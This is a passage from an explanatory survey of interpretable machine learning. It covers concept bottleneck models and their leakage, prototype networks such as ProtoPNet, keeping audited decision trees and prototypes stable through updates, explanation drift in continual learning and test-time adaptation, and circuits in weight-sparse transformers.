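In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) freeze such a network and find a direction in its activations for each concept. For "stripes", they collect 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, which can come from a different dataset, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents stripes. An image's score for a concept is how far its activations extend along that concept's direction, and a sparse linear model predicts the label from the scores. Despite its name, the result is a new model that predicts from concept scores, rather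 than a post hoc explanation like LIME's.

The directions can also come from text. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and captions into the same space, so its representation of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for stripes. This works less well for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

On one collection of skin images, a bottleneck with eight concepts ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the bottleneck also matched the original on a second collection, but their figures there are 73.6% for the bottleneck and 82.1% for the original.

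*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3, a language model, to propose the concepts that a person would otherwise have to choose. GPT-3 lists the features that help people recognise each class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deletes long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images. It also deletes concepts too similar to a class name, because otherwise the model might explain the label "lemon" with the concept "lemon".

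Oikarinen and colleagues then train a layer in which each unit's output should match CLIP's scores for one of the remaining concepts across the training images. They drop the units that match poorly. The final layer uses 25 to 35 concepts per class. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their model had 4,505 concepts and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

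GPT-3 may list concepts that the network cannot detect. To avoid this, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, find the network's features first and name them afterwards. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations to get a large dictionary of features. They then compare each feature's direction with CLIP's representations of 20,000 common English words and name the feature after the closest word. A linear classifier on these features was 72.9% accurate on ImageNet, while one trained directly on the same CLIP activations reached 73.3%.

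The names are less reliable than this accuracy might suggest. In a user study, people saw less in common among the images that activated a feature when the feature matched its assigned word poorly, and some features had no clear meaning. The names also depend on the vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the word list, two bridge features were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead.

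Recent work mostly improves parts of these methods. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o and a medical version of CLIP to find and annotate concepts in chest x-rays. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a network's representation, uses a multimodal language model to describe and score them, and rebuilds each image's representation from a few of them. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the leaves of a fixed decision tree as concepts for tabular data.

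### Leakage

A concept score can contain more information than the concept's name expresses, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose two species both have yellow bills, but the model usually gives one a "yellow bill" score of 0.99 and the other 0.91. Anyone checking the concepts would count both scores as correct. But the final step can use the small difference to tell the species apart, and a reader of the weights would wrongly conclude that bill colour separates them.

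*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. For example, if two equally common species share every listed attribute, the true concepts allow only 50% accuracy in telling them apart. A model that reaches 80% has 30 percentage points of leakage, which must come from information other than the true concepts.

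Leakage can also make corrections harmful. If the birdwatcher confirms that both bills are yellow and the program enters 1 for each, she erases the difference in scores that the final step was using. This probably helps explain why true concept values made the x-ray model worse when λ was 0.01. Concept errors had so little weight that training did little to keep the scores close to the true concept values.

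Other measures of leakage compare the information in predicted and true concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates how much more information about the label a predicted concept contains than its true value does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with learned vectors instead of one number, scored 0.098. An energy-based model scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image without relying on its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not guarantee that a model reasons through its concepts. Each design was trained only once, so small differences between scores may not mean much.

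One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the final step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this design, the hard concept bottleneck, as an ad hoc way to limit the information that gets through. In the cuckoo model, rounding would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.99, but it would also remove uncertainty, since a score of 0.51 would count as a definite yes. Independent training also helps, because it prevents the final step from learning what the small differences mean.

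### Scores that do not match their names

A model can predict accurately even from meaningless concept scores if it has enough of them. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, these models were nearly as accurate as bottlenecks with the same number of real concepts.

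Random scores can preserve the information a network uses to make predictions. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and the random scores are s1 = 2a + b and s2 = a − b. Then a = (s1 + s2) / 3 and b = (s1 − 2 × s2) / 3. The final step can therefore recover both activations and make the same predictions as the original network, whatever names someone gives s1 and s2. Real networks have many more activations, but these tend to vary together in a limited number of ways, so a moderate number of random scores can preserve most of the information.

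Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested the names directly, using drawings of coloured and textured shapes for which they knew every true concept. They trained the concept scores in different ways. For the final step, they compared the usual classifier, which learns from the scores, with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| Source of concept labels | Accuracy with learned classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
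|---|---|---|
| True labels, same type of image | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier masked the problem every time because it adapted to whatever the scores contained. The result in the last row is barely better than guessing, which would give about 3%. Random labelling errors did little damage because they largely cancelled out during training, but consistent errors did not cancel out, such as when a labelling model labels a boat as present wherever it detects water.

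The 4% is probably a worse result than Grounding DINO would produce on ordinary photographs, because this object detector was trained on natural images and had trouble with geometric shapes on a white background. To check how well concept directions learned from another dataset will transfer to a task, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose training a classifier to distinguish the concept images from the task images. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the worse the concept scores transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. The check needs no concept labels for the task.

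Editing the model is another way to test whether its concepts are named accurately. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck on photographs in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds always on water. They then removed every concept that did not describe a bird. Accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%, and on waterbirds over land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing the bird concepts instead cut overall accuracy from 82.8% to 60.8%. A person could predict what each edit would do from the concept names, which is better evidence that the names are accurate than a high accuracy score. These edits changed how the model treats every image, unlike the birdwatcher's correction. They were similar to setting the asthma contribution to 0 in the pneumonia model.

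### What the list of concepts leaves out

Even perfectly measured concepts may not be enough to identify the label. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from another dataset on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from the original network's 70.1% to 52.0%. They think the concepts were too coarse to separate similar classes. Accuracy rose to 60.0% when they used 527 text descriptions with CLIP, which supports that explanation.

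They recovered most of the remaining accuracy by adding a second path, called a residual predictor, from the network's activations to the label. This brought the model with 170 concepts up to 68.0%, but 16 of those percentage points depended on a path that nobody can read. Koh and colleagues had already noted that such a path makes clean corrections impossible. If the birdwatcher sets "yellow bill" to 0, the second path may still respond to the pale bill in the photograph. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise describes the design as keeping the original performance but making the model less faithful to the bottleneck.

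Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit this problem by training the concept part first and freezing it, so that the second path learns only to correct the concept part's errors. A user can switch off the second path to see the predictions made from the concepts alone. In their analysis, the path mainly changed predictions that were wrong, though they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are inadequate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a path as another form of leakage, but notes that forcing a model to use the bottleneck alone can sharply reduce its accuracy. A developer who adds a second path should at least report how often it changes the predicted label.

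### Comparing parts with stored examples

Prototype networks don't need a list of concepts. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It needs only a species label for each bird photograph and learns which parts of the birds to use as references.

The network first turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents a patch of the image. A prototype is a list of the same length, and each of the 200 species has ten. For every prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the photograph and calculates:

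*similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))*

Here d is the distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2.

The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one example, Chen and colleagues gave the network a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype for that species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. If both weights were 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's score. The network computes a score for every species this way and predicts the species with the highest one.

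During training, the network first learns patch representations that lie close to prototypes of the right species and far from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training image of its species, so that people can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights, pushing those that link a prototype to other species towards zero. This reduces reasoning of the form "it is a woodpecker because it does not look like a sparrow".

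ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes, depending on which network it was built on. Combining three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy on cropped photographs, close to the best models of the time, but a reader then has to look through three sets of prototypes.

### What "this looks like that" leaves out

ProtoPNet's explanation is part of its computation. A reader can check which known example it matched to the woodpecker's head and how much that match added to the score, then redo the sum. A saliency map could highlight the head, but it would not provide the example or the amount.

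The reader cannot tell from the score of 6.499 why the two heads matched. The match might depend on the red feathers, the shape of the beak, the lighting or a blurred background. The box showing where the match occurred is also approximate. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the program stretches the 7 by 7 map of similarities over the whole photograph before drawing a box around the strongest area. In a deep network, a cell's numbers can depend on pixels outside its square, so the box may leave out something that affected the match.

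Chen and colleagues report that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. They support this with examples but do not measure how often people would agree. Some prototypes had closest patches from several different species, and these prototypes were usually pieces of background. A program can find and remove them automatically by checking for a mixture of species, but it could miss a prototype of reeds if one species nearly always appears in front of reeds.

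*This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) addresses this problem by adding a separate explanation of each prototype. The explanation may tell the reader more, but it reintroduces a post hoc method, so someone has to check whether it describes the similarity correctly. Prototypes are also harder to correct than named concepts. A birdwatcher who notices a bad match can delete the prototype or reduce its weight, but she can't change "yellow bill" from 0.9 to 0, because the network has no separate value for the colour of the bill.

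## What happens to a readable model when it learns from new data?

After a hospital checks and approves a decision tree, it keeps collecting patient records. A tree trained on the larger dataset would probably predict better, but it may have little in common with the one the doctors checked. Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* that audits take a long time, so owners keep using an outdated model until they can carry out another audit. The problem is harder to notice in neural networks with named concepts or prototypes, because the names and reference pictures can stay the same while the network changes, and they may no longer mean what they did when somebody checked them.

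### Why a few new records can replace a whole tree

CART builds a decision tree from the top down. Suppose a test on age separates high-risk from low-risk patients slightly better than a test on blood pressure. Twenty new records could reverse that order. CART would then split the patients by blood pressure first and choose every later test using different groups, so the old and new trees might have no branches in common.

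Decision trees found by exact or near-exact search are more stable than CART's but still unstable, according to *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023). Bertsimas and Digalakis trace the instability to the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform almost equally well. When this set contains many different trees, a small change in the data can change which one ranks first.

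Because the trees are nearly tied, the old and new ones may well give most patients the same prediction. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, therefore distinguish retrained models that make the same predictions from those that have the same form. To compare form, they trained 50 versions of each model on each of ten datasets, in five rounds of ten. Within a round, they left out a different tenth of the data for each version, so any two versions shared eight-ninths of their training cases. Even so, decision trees were among the least consistent in which inputs they used, while linear models were the most consistent.

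The result for linear models is less impressive than it seems, because ridge regression, one of the types tested, normally gives every input a non-zero weight. Its list of inputs can therefore hardly change, even if the weights do. The linear models were also the least accurate.

### Measuring how far a tree has moved

To compare two trees, Bertsimas and Digalakis turn each path from the top to a leaf into a set of ranges and a label. One path might cover patients aged 60 to 90 and predict high risk. The order of the tests doesn't matter, since two trees that apply the same conditions in a different order give every patient the same prediction.

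For each numerical input, the distance between two paths is the shift in the lower limit plus the shift in the upper limit, divided by twice the input's full range. If ages run from 20 to 90 and the new path starts at 65 instead of 60, the distance is 5 / (2 × 70), or about 0.036. A different label adds a fixed penalty, such as 8 in trees with four levels of tests. A program then pairs the paths of the two trees to minimize the total distance. If one tree has more paths than the other, each leftover path adds an amount that depends on how much of the input ranges it covers. Dividing the total by an upper bound for trees of that depth gives a percentage.

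Bertsimas and Digalakis tried this on records of patients with sarcoma, a type of tumour, using half of the training data and then all of it. With CART tuned in the usual way, the tree went from four levels and five inputs to two levels and two inputs, a distance of 11.21%. Large changes can give small percentages because the upper limit on the distance is very loose. When they shifted a tree's thresholds by half their range on average, the distance was only about 12.5%.

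Their own method produced two trees that used the same inputs and differed in one threshold, a distance of 0.18%. It trains many trees on resampled versions of the early data and many more on resampled versions of the full data. To measure the stability of each tree trained on the full data, it calculates that tree's average distance from all the early trees. It then discards a tree if another is more stable and at least as accurate, or more accurate and at least as stable. This usually leaves about five trees, and the developer picks one.

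On six medical datasets, picking the most stable of these trees instead of the most accurate reduced the average distance by 38% but lowered the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.76. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5.) The loss in AUC may be smaller when compared with ordinary practice, because on three of the datasets the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than the tree from the usual tuning procedure.

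The method finds a tree close to the average of many early trees, so its result may not be especially close to the approved tree that a hospital's doctors checked.

### Charging for each change

Simmons and colleagues start from the approved tree. Their algorithm, keep-regrow, looks for an updated tree with a low value of:

*loss = errors + α × nodes + β × new nodes*

Errors are the training cases that the tree misclassifies, and nodes are all the tree's tests and leaves. If the algorithm changes the input or threshold in a test, that test and everything below it count as new. A larger α favours smaller trees, and a larger β favours trees that keep more of the old tree.

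Take an invented tree with three tests and four leaves, and set α to 5. New records have arrived, and the algorithm has three options:

| Option | Errors | Nodes | New nodes | Loss if β = 1 | Loss if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole tree | 60 | 7 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Regrow the whole tree | 48 | 7 | 7 | 90 | 104 |
| Regrow only the right branch | 50 | 7 | 3 | 88 | 94 |

If the algorithm could only keep or regrow the whole tree, it would regrow it at β = 1 and keep it at β = 3. Regrowing avoids 12 errors and adds 7 new nodes, so the two options tie when β is 12/7, or about 1.7. Replacing just one branch is better than both options at β = 1 and at β = 3, because it avoids 10 of the 12 errors and leaves the doctors only three nodes to check.

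To find such options, the algorithm starts at the top test. It compares the loss from keeping that test and improving the branches below it with the loss from growing a new tree at that point, using a method such as CART, and then pruning it. It chooses the option with the lower loss and treats each lower node in the same way. In one example, Simmons and colleagues built a tree from a tenth of the standard iris flower dataset and updated it with the full dataset. The algorithm kept the first two nodes and replaced the third, along with the two below it.

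They recommend setting α to 5 and β to 1. On six large datasets, with training batches of 1,000 cases, these settings kept more of the old tree than full retraining did and reduced accuracy by only a fraction of a percent. Setting β to 0 also usually kept more of the old tree, without reducing accuracy, because the algorithm then keeps any branch that does as well on the training data as its replacement. A very high β preserves the whole tree but prevents it from learning anything.

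An owner should adjust β as data accumulates, because the loss counts errors over all the data so far while the penalty for a new node stays fixed. If the invented dataset grew tenfold with the same error rates, regrowing the whole tree would prevent 120 errors instead of 12. Regrowing would then score much better than keeping the tree at β = 3, even though it would improve accuracy by no more than before.

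Simmons and colleagues also compared keep-regrow with Extremely Fast Decision Trees (EFDT), which update a tree as data arrive in a stream. EFDT replaces a test whenever another offers a statistically significant improvement in information gain, a measure of how much a test reduces uncertainty about the label. Sometimes this only moves the most informative test to the top, and the reviewers get a rearranged tree that predicts no better.

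EFDT often stayed close to its previous version, but some updates left very little of the old tree, for example when it replaced the top test. After 10,000 cases, it was still less accurate than keep-regrow after 1,000. This comparison comes from keep-regrow's developers. EFDT's designers aimed for speed, so EFDT might do better on much longer streams.

Nobody audited a tree in these experiments. Simmons and colleagues assume that fewer new nodes mean less work, which is plausible but crude. By their count, moving a threshold from 140 to 141 makes every node below it new, while Bertsimas and Digalakis's measure would show almost no change. Nodes that the algorithm keeps may also need checking. If a leaf still predicts low risk but many of the recent patients who reached it have died, doctors should want to know, even though the rule looks the same.

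### Forgetting in neural networks

Keep-regrow uses all the data collected so far, but developers often update a neural network on new data alone because storing and reusing old data can be expensive or raise privacy problems. Training then changes the weights to reduce errors on the new cases, which may make the network less accurate on the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

*Locally Linear Continual Learning for Time Series based on VC-Theoretical Generalization Bounds* (Ferreira, Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice developers face as a balance between stability and plasticity. Stability here means staying accurate on old data, whereas for trees it meant keeping the same form. Plasticity is the ability to learn from new data. A network that never changes keeps its accuracy on old data but can't learn from new data.

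One way to reduce the conflict is to add new parts without changing the old ones. Ferreira and colleagues do this in SyMPLER, a forecasting model made of several linear formulas, each for a different range of conditions. SyMPLER compares its average error with that of a naive forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. When SyMPLER's error is higher, it starts storing cases. If the error stays higher for long enough, SyMPLER fits a new formula to the stored cases.

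The old formulas stay the same, so a reader who has checked them only needs to read the new one, but the list of formulas can become long. The method is mainly for inputs that move into new ranges, such as unusually hot weather. If the relationship between inputs and output changes within a familiar range, an old formula can be wrong even though it is still easy to read.

### Keeping prototypes in place

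Image classifiers are harder to divide up because all the prototypes depend on the same network. When a prototype network learns new bird species, its representation of every photograph can shift, so a prototype that used to match a woodpecker's head might now match the branch behind it. *ICICLE* (Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2023) calls this interpretability concept drift, a form of explanation drift.

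ICICLE adapts ProtoPNet to learn species in several groups, without storing any photographs from earlier groups. Before each new group, it saves a copy of the network. During training, it runs the new photographs through both versions and adds a penalty for each old prototype:

*penalty = sum over all cells of |old similarity − new similarity| × mask*

The mask is 1 for the cells that match the prototype best and 0 for the rest. In the main experiments, it selects one of the grid's 49 cells. Suppose the similarity between a head prototype and its best-matching cell drops from 4.0 to 3.4, while the similarity of another cell rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The first change adds 0.6 to the penalty and the second adds nothing. The network can therefore change how it represents parts of the image that have little to do with the prototype. When Rymarczyk and colleagues penalised changes to the whole representation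 instead, the network learned less well.

Their formal measure of drift averages the same differences over all the cells, without a mask. If only those two cells changed, the drift would be (0.6 + 1.0) / 49, or about 0.03.

The main comparison measured how much the area a prototype highlights before later training overlaps with the area it highlights afterward. The overlap score is the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once. ICICLE averaged 0.728, compared with 0.151 for plain fine-tuning. If the two areas are the same size, a score of 0.728 means they share about 84% of their area, and 0.151 means about 26%.

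The next table shows accuracy after training on four groups of birds in turn. The network is given each photograph's group and only has to choose among the species in that group. EWC is an established method that limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. "Frozen" means the main network did not change during training.

| Method | Accuracy on first group | Accuracy on last group | Average overlap |
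|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.7% | 75.9% | 0.151 |
| EWC | 24.4% | 60.2% | 0.334 |
| ICICLE | 52.3% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Frozen | 80.6% | 45.5% | not given |

Plain fine-tuning learned the last group well but forgot nearly everything about the first. The frozen network did the reverse. Rymarczyk and colleagues say it preserved the prototypes best, which is expected because the weights behind them never changed. ICICLE is a good compromise on these figures, but it still recognised far fewer of the first birds than the frozen network did, so keeping the highlighted areas in place didn't prevent forgetting.

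The task is much harder when the network has to choose among all 200 species, where ICICLE's accuracy was 23.3% on the first group and 48.6% on the last. ICICLE is also less accurate than black boxes built for this kind of learning. When the groups were known, its accuracy averaged over training was 65.4%, compared with 77.5% for a method called PASS.

High overlap also does not guarantee that a prototype still responds to the same feature, or that the feature was relevant in the first place. A prototype might highlight the same head before and after an update but respond first to its shape and later to its colour. If a prototype matched a branch from the start, ICICLE's penalty would help preserve that match.

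### A vocabulary of fixed rules

Tree of Concepts, by Cho and colleagues, keeps the meanings of its concepts from changing by defining them with fixed rules. It trains a decision tree of up to four levels on the first part of the data and then leaves the tree unchanged. Each leaf becomes a concept. One might be "over 50, blood pressure above 150 and a history of smoking".

A small neural network then learns to predict which leaf a patient belongs to. It gives each leaf a probability, and a final linear step turns these probabilities into a prediction. Training penalises both wrong leaves and wrong labels. When new data arrive, the network and the final step train on them together with a sample of stored older cases, a technique called replay. People don't need to annotate the rules, because a program can find the right leaf by running each patient through the tree.

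Cho and colleagues tested the method on data about heart disease, diabetes and deaths in intensive care. They divided the intensive care records, from the MIMIC-III database, once by year of admission and once by age, and divided the other two datasets by age. Each pair of figures below gives the average score on earlier parts of the data, then on the current part. All three methods used replay.

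| Data | Measure | Decision tree | XGBoost | Tree of Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | AUC | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Diabetes | Macro-F1 | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| MIMIC-III by year | AUC | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.82 |
| MIMIC-III by age | AUC | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

Macro-F1 is an accuracy score that gives rare and common classes equal weight. Tree of Concepts scored far higher than the ordinary tree throughout. Its lead over XGBoost was usually about 0.02, roughly the same size as the standard errors, which suggests that it roughly matched a strong black box.

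Replay accounts for much of Tree of Concepts' success on old data. Without replay, Tree of Concepts scored 0.57 on earlier years of MIMIC-III and XGBoost scored 0.72. The replay memory was also large relative to the training data in two of the datasets. It had room for 8,192 of the 30,000 training cases in MIMIC-III, and for 2,048 cases in the heart disease experiment, enough to store all 180 training patients.

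Freezing the tree helped. When Cho and colleagues built a new tree for each part of the data, the score on earlier heart disease patients fell from 0.80 to 0.73, and the score on earlier diabetes patients fell from 0.59 to 0.49. This makes sense because a new tree gives the final step a new set of concepts to learn.

But a frozen vocabulary can't express a new concept. In the diabetes experiment, the first part of the data contained only people aged 18 to 34. A tree trained on them can't learn to separate people aged 50 from people aged 80, even if that distinction matters for diabetes. The model also couldn't use a new blood test, because the method assumes that the inputs stay the same. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the first tree, and they leave updating the vocabulary to future work.

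The heart disease tree must have been especially coarse. Each leaf needed at least 50 training patients, so a dataset of 180 patients allowed at most three leaves. An ordinary tree with three leaves can make only three different predictions, but Tree of Concepts can make many more because its leaf probabilities vary from patient to patient. Those probabilities may contain information that isn't in the rules, which is the leakage problem again. Cho and colleagues report that using the true leaves instead of the predicted ones made little difference to performance. This is evidence against leakage, but three leaves alone seem unlikely to have matched XGBoost.

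The network also only approximates the rules. Its most probable leaf was correct for 81% to 91% of patients, depending on the dataset. For the rest, that leaf's rule didn't describe the patient, so a doctor might read that a patient's blood pressure is above 150 when it is 130. A program can easily catch this kind of mistake by checking the rule against the patient's record.

Even when the leaf is right, the explanation can change because the final step keeps learning. The same leaf may count as evidence for heart disease one year and against it the next. The claim that explanations don't drift therefore applies to what the concepts mean, not to how the model uses them. Cho and colleagues also did not test the explanations on clinicians, so there is no evidence yet that clinicians find them easier to understand or trust.

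### Steering a network towards chosen features

Some researchers try to control explanation drift in ordinary networks, without prototypes or a bottleneck, usually by storing saliency maps for a few old images and penalising the network if its maps for those images change later. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) object in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* that the stored maps come from the network itself. If the network already relied on the leaves behind a bird when the map was stored, the penalty trains it to keep doing so. ICICLE's penalty has the same weakness because it also compares the network with an earlier copy of itself.

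Their alternative, C3L, takes its standard from outside the network. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a separate image model marks where those features appear in the stored photographs. Training rewards the network for basing its prediction on the marked areas. A second penalty discourages changes in the pattern of background relevance, though the overall strength of that relevance can still fall.

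Elisha and colleagues compared C3L with RRR, a method that preserves stored saliency maps, using the same technique to produce the maps for both. After a standard image network had learned ten groups of birds in turn, its average accuracy was 79.7% with C3L and 73.3% with RRR, compared with 83.0% when it was trained on all the birds at once. C3L's maps also matched human outlines of the birds better than those of the original version of RRR.

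The better maps are weak evidence on their own. C3L trains the network to produce maps that highlight beaks and wings, which could make the maps more plausible without changing what the predictions depend on. Accuracy on images with misleading cues is a stronger test. On photographs with added noise that the network could learn to use as a shortcut, C3L reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for a method designed specifically to reduce such shortcuts and 31.5% for the original RRR. This suggests that C3L changed what the network used as well as the maps.

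C3L also has a form of the vocabulary problem, because its training pushes the network away from any important feature that the language model leaves out. The risk may be small for birds, whose distinguishing features are well known, but it would be larger in a medical task where nobody is sure which signs are useful.

### Does a stable explanation mean that the update worked?

A frozen network keeps its prototypes and a very high β keeps the whole tree, in both cases because the model has learned little or nothing. Explanations can also stay the same while predictions get worse. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) shows this for methods that adapt a model to a new hospital using only unlabelled images. Such methods are attractive where labels are expensive, since hospitals stain and scan tissue differently.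 The study tested 17 options, including no adaptation, on five networks and two sets of tissue images, for a total of 2,958 runs.

For each run, they compared heatmaps from before and after adaptation. Their Explanation Stability Index averages six measures of agreement, such as how much the most important fifth of the image overlaps between the two heatmaps. A score of 1 means the heatmap did not change. They also measured the AUC and the calibration error, which is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

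| Method | Stability of heatmap | Change in AUC | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| T3A | 1.000 | −0.134 | +0.199 |
| LAME | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| CoTTA | 0.900 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Tent | 0.849 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| BN-Adapt | 0.786 | −0.016 | +0.010 |

T3A made the predictions much worse but left the heatmaps unchanged, because it adjusts only the templates that the last step uses to recognise each class. The heatmaps reflect the rest of the network, which stays frozen, so a pathologist who looked only at them would not have seen that the predictions had got worse.

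Checking accuracy as well would not have caught every failure. Bahumanya and colleagues found 54 runs in which the AUC moved by less than 0.02 but the calibration error rose by more than 0.05. Of these, 51 used T3A or LAME, neither of which changes the heatmaps.

Drift depended largely on how much of the network a method could change. Heatmaps moved most in two older types of image network, where adaptation affected many layers. In the three newer types, adaptation could change only a few parameters near the end, and average stability was at least 0.997. Bahumanya and colleagues acknowledge that perfect stability is partly to be expected when most of the network is frozen. Heatmaps also moved further with more adaptation steps.

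A changed heatmap is not a reliable sign of failure either. CoTTA and Tent changed the heatmaps noticeably and did no measurable harm on average. However, the largest average gain in AUC from any method was only 0.001, so the study can't show what happens to explanations when adaptation succeeds. Explanations might have to change in that case, especially if the new hospital's images contain different cues.

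In some cases a model's explanations clearly should change. Suppose a hospital stops giving asthmatic patients with pneumonia the extra care that made asthma look protective, and more of them die. An additive model retrained on the new records might change asthma's contribution from −0.4 to +0.3. Any stability measure would count this change against the model, but the new version is a better guide to which patients are now at risk. Penalising every change in the explanation would push the model to keep the old value.

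## Can a language model be trained so that its circuits can be read?

A concept bottleneck makes the last step of an image classifier readable and leaves the rest of the network opaque. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole path readable in small language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that a person can follow some behaviours from input to output, one connection at a time.

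### Why an ordinary transformer is hard to read

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each place in the list is called a channel. The layers run in sequence, and each one reads the channels and adds to their values. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of units called neurons compute new values from each token's own channels. The model then turns the last token's final channel values into a probability for every possible next token.

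In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. In a model with 2,048 channels, each neuron reads from and writes to all of them, so explaining a single neuron means considering 4,096 connections. Each channel also carries contributions from every neuron in the earlier layers.

Individual neurons rarely have one meaning. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, produced superposition on purpose. They first trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, but let only the eight most active ones pass on a signal at any token. Some of its neurons were easy to describe, such as one that responded to planning verbs like "brainstorm"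 and another that responded to loud noises. They then trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up as a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons, which no short description would fit.

### Holding most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues begin with a dense transformer. After every training step, their program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remains. A weight set to zero at one step can become nonzero later, because the program still updates it and keeps the new value if it is large enough. The program also allows only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

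A neuron with only a few connections can't read from or write to hundreds of channels, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many of them. One part of the model, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it, stays dense. Gao and colleagues allow this because the table is easy to interpret and the sparse weights then don't have to learn these probabilities.

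They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, in each of which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. In a circuit, a node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the main channels. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, a pruning program gives every node an on/off switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data (mean ablation).

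The program looks for the smallest set of nodes that still performs the task with a loss of 0.15, which is the loss from always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote has to close with one, and the same goes for double quotes. Suppose the model has read print('hello and must choose the closing quote. Gao and colleagues traced the computation as follows:

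1. Two neurons in the first neuron layer respond to the opening quote. One is a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quote. The other is a quote type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, looks back from the last token. It compares a number from the last token, the query, with a number from each earlier token, the key. The quote detector supplies the key, so the head attends mostly to the opening quote.
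3. The head copies a third number, the value, from the tokens it attends to. The quote type classifier supplies the value. A negative value makes the model predict a single quote, and a positive value makes it predict a double quote.

To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose the query is 2, the key of the opening quote is 3, and the keys of ten other tokens are 0. A head attends to each token in proportion to *e* raised to the power of query × key, which is about 403 for the quote and 1 for each of the others. The quote therefore gets 403/413, or about 98%, of the attention. If its value is −1 and the other values are 0, the head writes −0.98, and the model closes the string with a single quote.

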